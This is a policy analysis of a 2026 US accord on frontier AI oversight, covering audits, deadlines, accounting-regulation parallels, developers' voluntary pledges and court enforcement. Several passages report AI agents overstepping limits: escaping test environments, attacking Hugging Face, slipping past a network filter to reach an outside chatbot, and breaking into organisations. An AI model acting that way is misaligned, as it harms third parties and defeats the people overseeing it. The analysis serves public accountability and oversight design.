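The accord starts with internal controls. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The monitoring covers training as well as deployment, so it could catch a misbehaving agent months before its release. The companies also promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Read literally, this promises a result, so another break-in like July's attack on Hugging Face would violate it. But the text does not specify how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to act, or what the developer must then do.

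An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Banks and large manufacturers have similar internal audit departments. The accord does not prevent a company from staffing the team with the engineers who built the controls.

Each company must also work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. If a developer sets its software to stop an agent after 1,000 attempts to reach an outside computer, and the software always does so, the auditor can truthfully report that the control works, even if ten attempts are enough for a break-in. Accountants assess a control's design separately from its operation, and the accord clearly commits companies only to an assessment of operation.

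Finally, each company designates an independent committee of its board to oversee the auditors and the internal teams, receive their reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they find. OpenAI already had a safety committee with the power to delay a release. The accord does not define "independent", which matters at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace a director who displeases him.

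The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and acknowledged that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### Where enforcement is missing

The table sets the accord, together with the milestones that the White House announced in December, against the five steps of enforcement.

| Step | What the companies agreed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
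| Deciding who is bound | Six companies signed | A definition of a frontier model; terms for joining or leaving |
| Setting the rule | Four layers of control, with minimum internal standards to follow | Common danger thresholds or test methods |
| Detecting a breach | An internal team and an external auditor | A named auditor; access for a public agency; a duty to publish findings |
| Ruling on it | Review by a committee of the company's own board | A decision-maker outside the company |
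| Imposing a sanction | Nothing | Any penalty |

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no common auditor or testing method. Two companies can therefore both comply and still give the public results that nobody can compare.

The 2023 White House pledges made nobody responsible for receiving reports about the developer that released its model before outside experts had finished testing it for biological risks. The accord improves on this because the external auditor could report the release to the board committee, which could tell management to withdraw the model until the tests were complete. But the committee could also decide that two days of testing were enough, and neither it nor the auditor would have to tell anyone outside the company.

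### The December deadlines

The accord contained no dates. On 3 December, administration officials met representatives of the six companies and set deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce internal controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are to be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date, according to the White House statement that CNA quotes.

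The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) describes these as firm deadlines, but "will aim" is softer than that. The order of the dates is also awkward. Companies must hire auditors a month before they need standards for the auditors to check. The board committees' first reviews are due on the same day as the standards, so those reviews can hardly draw on a full audit of how well the new controls work.

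The companies also agreed to coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls, as Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reports. This gives the Forum a task close to SAFA's intended role of certifying auditors. The choice may have suited Meta, which belongs to the Forum but is not one of the companies building SAFA.

A company that misses a date faces no penalty under the accord. Officials could criticise it or call another meeting. They could also use powers outside the accord, such as refusing the company government contracts, but they have not promised to. Outsiders might not notice a missed date, since a company can hire an auditor without announcing it. A company could also meet the deadline by signing a contract on 30 December for a two-week check of a single control.

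The officials at the December meeting came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he has supervised both FINRA and the body that inspects the auditors of public companies. His present job gives him much less power over the AI companies. The task force coordinates federal policy and consults companies, consumers and religious groups, among others. It must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). If that period began with the announcement, it ends on 1 February 2027, the day after the last of the companies' deadlines. The report would be a natural place to record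 which companies met them, but the accord gives the task force no right to see an audit.

### What makes an audit informative

A favourable audit is useful evidence only if the auditor would probably have found any serious problem. Suppose half of all developers have a serious flaw in their controls, and an auditor passes every sound developer. If the auditor also passes 80% of the flawed ones, 44% of the developers that pass have a flaw. If the auditor passes only 10% of the flawed ones, the figure falls to 9%. A reader told only that a developer passed can't tell how often the auditor misses serious flaws.

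How much an auditor finds depends first on access. To check controls, an auditor needs the model itself, logs, training records, incident reports and conversations with staff. Sample size also matters. If a control fails in a share *p* of cases and the auditor checks *n* cases at random, the chance of missing every failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a control fails in 1% of cases, an auditor who checks 50 has a 60% chance of finding no failures. Checking 300 cuts that to about 5%. The calculation assumes random selection, so it doesn't hold if the developer picks the cases.

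The auditor also needs a standard to audit against. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting rules that the company did not write. An AI auditor can check a developer's conduct against the developer's own safety framework, but that only shows whether the developer did what it said it would, and a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one.

Independence is the condition with the best experimental evidence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund,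 while a second team repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants responded by polluting less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from stopping plants from paying their auditors. But the accord doesn't rule out having AI companies pay their own auditors, as plants did under the system that failed in Gujarat.

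Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs a company that sells AI audits, so strict rules on qualifications might bring her business, but the accord's text does have the gaps she describes. One conflict she describes is a firm auditing controls that it helped a developer design. She also argues that AI audits need two kinds of expertise, because people who can attack a model may know little about testing a company's governance, while accountants who can test governance may know little about attacking a model.

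An auditor who finds a problem must also be free to report it, but the accord requires reports only to the company's own board committee. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave it confidential information, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's public report. Developers have legitimate secrets, including details that would help an attacker. A contract could let the developer remove such details while guaranteeing the auditor's right to publish its overall conclusion and to state that the developer had removed something. For urgent dangers, the contract could also require the auditor to warn a government agency.

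### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more than the accord requires. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access to the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can follow a training run from the start, watch how staff use unreleased models, and see which warnings managers ignore, while an auditor who visits once a year sees whatever the company has prepared.

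It is unclear how much of this either company has put in place. The December milestones include no date for embedding anyone, and the accord does not commit the other four signatories to try it. BetaKit reports that in November's French-led call, Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to allow some independent testing of their models and to give early warnings of danger, but that Google and Meta did not sign.

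Working inside a company can weaken an evaluator's judgement. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept a team of examiners at Goldman Sachs, and one of them, Carmen Segarra, secretly recorded meetings in 2011 and 2012 in which her colleagues seemed reluctant to confront Goldman. Those examiners had legal authority and did not depend on Goldman for their jobs, whereas an AI evaluator would have only a contract that the company could decline to renew. Rotating evaluators every year or two would help, as would a rule that a developer can't dismiss one without giving its reasons to an outside body.

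### Grading the audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes grading audits by how much assurance they provide, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, because "audit" can mean anything from two weeks of testing to permanent access. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, which is close to the best current practice. Higher levels give auditors more confidential information and extend the audit to the whole company. Level 4 involves continuous checks designed to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor, the kind of checks two rival governments would need if they signed an AI treaty. The paper recommends level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

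The grade shows how thorough the audit was, separately from the verdict on what the auditor found. An insurer could use both, for instance by offering a discount only to developers that had passed at level 2. An audit at any level satisfies the accord, and a developer that chose level 1 would not have to disclose that a competitor had chosen a stricter level.

Accountants have begun to sell a more modest product. Desai writes that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the AI assurance company AIUC now combine a SOC 2 examination, a common type of report on a company's security controls, with technical tests of AI agents. Assessors repeat the tests every quarter, which suits software that changes often. The product seems more useful to companies deciding which agents to buy than to a public asking whether a developer should be training a particular model at all.

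### How accountants lost the right to police themselves

American accountants relied on one another to check their audits until 2002. From 1977, accounting firms with publicly traded clients could join a section of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants whose members had another firm review their work every three years. The profession also paid for a Public Oversight Board to monitor the reviews. No large firm failed a review. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen in 2001 and passed it, around the time Enron, one of Andersen's largest clients, was collapsing.

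Enron, an energy trader, hid debts in partnerships that its executives ran. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen risked losing both fees if it challenged the accounts. In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted that it had misstated its accounts by billions of dollars. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following month.

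The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation under the SEC. Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with it. The PCAOB writes the auditing standards, subject to the SEC's approval. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It can fine a firm or revoke its registration, and the firm can appeal to the SEC. Most of its money comes from fees that the Act requires public companies to pay.

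Sarbanes-Oxley also requires a committee of independent directors, not the managers whose accounts are under review, to hire, pay and supervise the auditor. The auditor may not design the client's financial systems or sell it several other services, and the lead partner must rotate off the audit after five years.

The accord includes the board committee and the external auditor but not the rules that make them independent. The committee oversees the auditor and receives its reports, but the text does not give the committee control over the auditor's hiring, pay or dismissal. An AI auditor that missed a serious flaw could be sued, and might lose customers if the mistake became public, but no equivalent of the PCAOB would inspect its work to find such mistakes.

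### What audit inspectors have found

PCAOB inspectors regularly find poor work. In 34% of the audits they reviewed in 2021, they concluded that the auditor had signed an opinion without enough evidence. The share was 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest US firms it was 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. These figures probably overstate how common bad audits are, because inspectors choose many of the riskier ones. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. But every large firm had passed peer review for 25 years, and audits probably didn't become this bad only after inspections began.

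Better evidence that inspection improves audits comes from abroad. Some countries let PCAOB inspectors visit their accounting firms, while others refused. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States and found that those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. The possibility of inspection seems to make auditors more willing to give clients bad news.

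China was among the countries that refused, and years of negotiation did not change its position. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would eventually ban companies from American stock markets if the PCAOB could not inspect their auditors, and in 2022 China let the inspectors in. They found serious deficiencies in all four of the audits they reviewed at KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and in three of the four at PwC's Hong Kong firm.

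Public inspection can also fail. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff in the United States obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from current and former PCAOB staff. They reviewed the working papers for those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, KPMG paid the SEC $50 million over this and cheating in internal training exams. An AI body that kept its test questions secret would face the same risk, because the few people qualified to write them are also the people developers want to hire.

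The PCAOB depends on political support too. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped that provision.

AI auditors may find it harder than accountants to stand up to their clients. The accord has only six signatories, so a specialist firm could lose much of its income if one of them stopped hiring it. The companies could reduce this pressure without a law by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat. SAFA could run the fund and inspect a sample of the audits if the developers agreed to open their files. Those terms should be settled before the companies sign their first audit contracts, which they have promised to do by the end of December.

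## How far developers have kept their voluntary commitments

Until outside auditors report, most of the evidence on whether developers keep their promises comes from documents the developers publish themselves. These documents suggest that the largest American developers have done much of what they promised the White House in 2023. Some companies never published the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul, and four leading developers have weakened or dropped promises to pause.

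### Scores on the White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models or runs a programme to detect insider threats. It applies them to 16 companies: the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. Two researchers separately scored every answer, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

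The 16 companies scored an average of 53% for keeping their voluntary commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership may not explain the difference, because the Forum admits only companies that can already show they have safety processes.

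Companies scored worst on protecting their model weights, and 11 of the 16 got zero. The study's abstract gives the average score for this commitment as 17% and its results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government. Eight companies got zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is surprising because a reward scheme works only if people know about it. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half the companies made no models that generate either and so met the commitment by default.

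A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so the company may still have kept it. A company with excellent security would score zero for security if it had published nothing about its measures. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish what they were doing, and a detailed description of security measures can help an attacker.

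The method can also give companies too much credit. Wang and colleagues counted a company's constructive steps even when its other actions worked against those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. A developer that gave outside experts two days with a model could probably score the same point for external red-teaming as one that gave them two months.

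The scores also don't show what the pledges changed. Every company had published information about its models' capabilities, for example, but companies have a commercial reason to do that even without a pledge.

### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is easier to check. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund counted twelve companies with such frameworks by early 2026. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and eleven others followed. Sixteen companies made the original commitment, so even if all twelve were signatories, four had not published a framework.

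The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Z.ai, which signed at Seoul as Zhipu.ai, still had no published framework in mid-2026. The institute also urges Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full framework.

The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. It used public documents up to 3 June 2026 and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts gave each company a grade in six areas, and the institute averaged the results. The table shows some of the grades beside the White House scores from Wang and colleagues, who did not cover the last five companies listed.

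| Company | White House pledges, 2024 | Overall grade, 2026 | Safety framework grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B- |
| Google (DeepMind) | 77% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | – | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- | D- |
| xAI | – | F | D |
| DeepSeek | – | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | F |

OpenAI can score both 83% and a C because the two exercises measured different things. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that a company had done what it promised, while the institute's reviewers judged whether its practices were good enough. A company that kept a weak promise could therefore still get a low grade.

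The index also includes things that have little to do with keeping promises, such as whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire or endorsed a statement on superintelligence in October 2025. The reviewers chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential, so nobody else can recalculate the results.

It is more specific about who makes decisions. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has danger thresholds but no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

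The reviewers could read a company's framework but could not watch the company apply it. Longer reports do not solve this. Dario Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic's model documentation already runs to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as their models approached danger thresholds. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

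### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, linked levels of dangerous capability to sets of safeguards. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time.

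Anthropic's promise had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was unconditional. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct them.

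Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic promised to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors did. Stronger protections, including security that could stop a foreign government from stealing Anthropic's model weights, became recommendations for the whole industry. The company also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it described as public goals rather than hard commitments.

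Anthropic (2026) said its danger thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial did not establish that the risk was high, and more powerful models tend to appear before such trials finish. The company also thought that one developer might be unable to build the safeguards for later models alone, and that the US government had little interest in requiring them of everyone. According to Futurism, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company did not think stopping would help anyone. Anthropic argued that less careful developers would take the lead if only the careful ones stopped.

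The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could force it to pause. Whether a model had crossed one depended heavily on the company's own judgement. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that the risks were under control. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement. Anthropic did publish a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised when it released the previous model.

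The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments and would instead rely on arguments it found reasonable. He added that the company had changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

The policy's published history gives this complaint some support. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had completed a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first put its stricter security standard into effect, it amended a footnote so that the standard no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders. The company disclosed both changes and described the second as minor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached its ninth version by July 2026, and five of the nine versions date from 2026.

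Williams and Freund disliked the February rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest revision to a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover some models Anthropic uses only internally.

But they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the extra disclosure. They also pointed out that the public would lose a warning. A developer that stops work because its model is too dangerous would attract governments' attention, but a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model would not have the same effect.

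Williams and Freund are probably right that openly revising a pledge is better than making one with an exit clause in a footnote. But their defence also supports much of the critics' case, because a promise that a company will keep only while its competitors keep similar ones cannot protect the public from competition among developers. Williams and Freund argue that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should have been pushing harder for regulation.

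The company has since tightened some of its procedures. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. The same month it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, whereas the old policy had at least implied a duty to pause.

### Pauses and withheld releases in 2026

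According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind endorsed a slowdown or pause in the first half of 2026, but only if many companies in several countries stopped together. Within months, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work without waiting for the others.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this type of training, a model learns from rewards for successful actions. The company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

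In September an agent in another training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to the chatbot incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

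OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. On 31 August it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused for several weeks its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks). It had already held back its Mythos model from February to June, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. Amodei said Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. The June freeze on Anthropic's models was ordered by the government rather than voluntary.

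On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. He said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

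This makes the November delay better evidence of caution than pauses that follow a break-in. A company whose agents have just attacked someone has lawyers, customers and politicians to worry about, so its pause is weak evidence that it would stop before any harm occurred.

It is less clear how much the delay will harm Anthropic. Mathur reports Amodei's view that six weeks is substantial when the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. But smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, and the company released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Its shares, which began trading on 19 November, rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though Tech Trenches acknowledges that purchases by index funds may explain part of the rise.

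### Who could check the restraint, and who could end it

In each of these voluntary cases, the developer decided to stop and kept the power to start again. Anthropic may extend its delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its safety work, but it can also declare itself satisfied and begin. OpenAI made resuming depend on its own confidence in its safeguards.

A withheld release is the easiest form of restraint to check, because customers can see whether a model is available. However, they cannot tell whether the developer withheld the model for safety or because it was not ready, or whether its staff are using the model internally.

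Training pauses are harder to confirm. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and nobody outside will see the day training begins. The company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, offers a partial check, because it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. The disclosure makes it more likely that Anthropic did delay the run, though the exact dates still come from the company.

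Embedded evaluators could provide a better check if their contracts let them report what they see. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators.

Anthropic's new waiting period needs such a check even more. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company will not use it for research that makes future models more capable, though safety and security work is exempt. Some research serves both purposes. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful. Anthropic decides which category each project belongs in.

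Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that outsiders cannot always tell when circumstances left it no choice. The wider record is similarly mixed. Developers have kept some promises to their own disadvantage and have sometimes held back when no outside authority required it. But they judge their own compliance and can revise a promise before it becomes hard to keep. Amodei himself now says that only a law can ensure that every developer complies, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

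SAFA could remove some of this discretion without a statute. Its members could agree that someone other than the developer decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that no member can change the rules for itself. A developer could still leave, but it would have to resign openly rather than publish a new version of its own policy.

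## When a court or agency can enforce a voluntary promise

A developer that breaks a voluntary safety promise may also break a law that doesn't mention AI. Consumer law punishes companies for misleading the public, and securities law punishes them for misleading investors. Negligence law makes careless companies pay for the injuries they cause. Contract law enforces promises that companies give in exchange for something.

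| Route | Who may sue | What they must prove | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception under the FTC Act | Only the FTC | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that affects their choices | Usually an order to stop; fines for breaking the order |
| State consumer law (California's version) | The attorney general and some local prosecutors; private people who lost money or property | An unlawful or unfair business practice, or one likely to deceive the public | Court orders and restitution; fines in public cases |
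| Securities fraud | The SEC; investors who bought or sold shares | An important false or misleading statement, made knowingly or recklessly; private investors must also show reliance and a resulting loss | Damages for investors; fines and bans on executives in SEC cases |
| Negligence | People the developer injured | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and harm that the failure caused | Damages |
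| Contract | The parties, and others they meant to benefit | A binding promise and a breach | Damages; occasionally an order to perform |

### Safety promises as advertising

Suppose a developer advertises that outside experts spend four weeks testing each major model, and then releases one after two days of testing. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC would have to show that the claim mattered to customers, but not that the developer meant to deceive anyone. The agency presumes that explicit claims matter, though the developer could reply that people choose a chatbot for its price and quality, and that few of them know how long the testing lasts.

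A first offence often costs a company little. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep their information private and then making some of it public. Facebook paid no fine, but it accepted a 20-year order. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. If an AI developer settled on similar terms, a practice it had adopted voluntarily would become a legal duty.

The same law applies to organisations that certify others. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and said it rechecked every holder each year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. SAFA would run the same risk if it certified auditors without doing the checks it advertised.

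Developers make many of their safety claims in blog posts and research reports rather than advertisements, but that may not protect them from consumer law in California. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's supreme court considered press releases and letters in which Nike had defended conditions at its suppliers' factories. The court held that a company's factual statements about its own operations can count as commercial speech even when they are part of a public debate, so false ones can violate consumer law.

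A practice can also be unfair even if the company made no promise about it. The FTC must then show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The FTC's order must be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order to maintain "reasonable" data security because it did not say what the company had to do. A detailed SAFA standard could give the agency precise terms to put in an order.

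### The FTC inquiry

A senior FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, for unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The agency had begun the inquiry that summer. On 14 October it sent both companies civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports.

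An unnamed source told Axios that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The source said the agency also planned to seek testimony from top executives. The marketing materials would let investigators compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

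The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law, and it can close an investigation without bringing a case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law.

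The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but deliberately tested them without safeguards that it builds into released models. In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped from their test environment. The company says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

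The complaint also accuses OpenAI of not doing the continuous, robust monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report. This allegation brings the case close to enforcing a voluntary safety framework. If OpenAI told the public that it followed certain policies but did not, the state can use the discrepancy as evidence of deception, even though no law required the company to adopt those policies.

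The nuisance claim does not depend on a promise. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as clean air or safe roads. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangered businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this danger outweighs the testing's social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. Local governments in the state sued paint companies in 2000 over lead paint in homes, and three agreed to pay $305 million in 2019.

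OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and the complaint says the company told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that these are losses of control the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The state still has to prove that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading, that its conduct was unlawful or unfair, or that its testing amounted to a nuisance.

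OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state disputes that OpenAI engaged constructively, alleging that the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

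California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 for each violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control once against each of the two named defendants, the fines would come to $400,000. If it counted the roughly 17,600 hostile actions that the complaint attributes to the agents in the Hugging Face attack the same way, the total would be $88 million. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, calculated largely by counting misleading communications about its pelvic implants.

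For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models could matter more than the fine. As of November, no court had ruled on the allegation that OpenAI broke the law.

Florida also sued OpenAI in June for deceptive practices, negligence, misrepresentation and nuisance, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). At least eight states have sued over harm from ChatGPT, including dangerous medical advice. A coalition of 15 states has demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

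### What changes when a developer lists its shares

Securities law covers private companies too, but investors can use it more easily against a listed one. An investor in a private company normally has to show they personally relied on a false statement. If shares trade on an efficient public market, courts presume the price reflects what the company has said, so thousands of buyers can sue together without each proving reliance. A fall in the share price when the truth comes out also helps them measure their loss.

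Anthropic took on this exposure when it listed its shares in November. Its prospectus also carries stricter liability under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which lets people who bought the newly issued shares sue over an important false statement without proving that the company meant to mislead them. If Anthropic had never planned the training delay described in its prospectus, those buyers could have a claim. The company could avoid damages by proving that any later fall in the share price had another cause.

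Warning investors about a risk gives a company some protection from lawsuits, unless the warning describes as a possibility something that has already happened. Alphabet, Google's parent, learned in 2018 that a software flaw had exposed users' private data. Its next quarterly reports did not mention the flaw and referred investors to its earlier risk warnings. An appeals court allowed investors to sue, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. A listed AI developer would risk a similar lawsuit if it warned that its agents "could" escape from a test when it knew that some already had.

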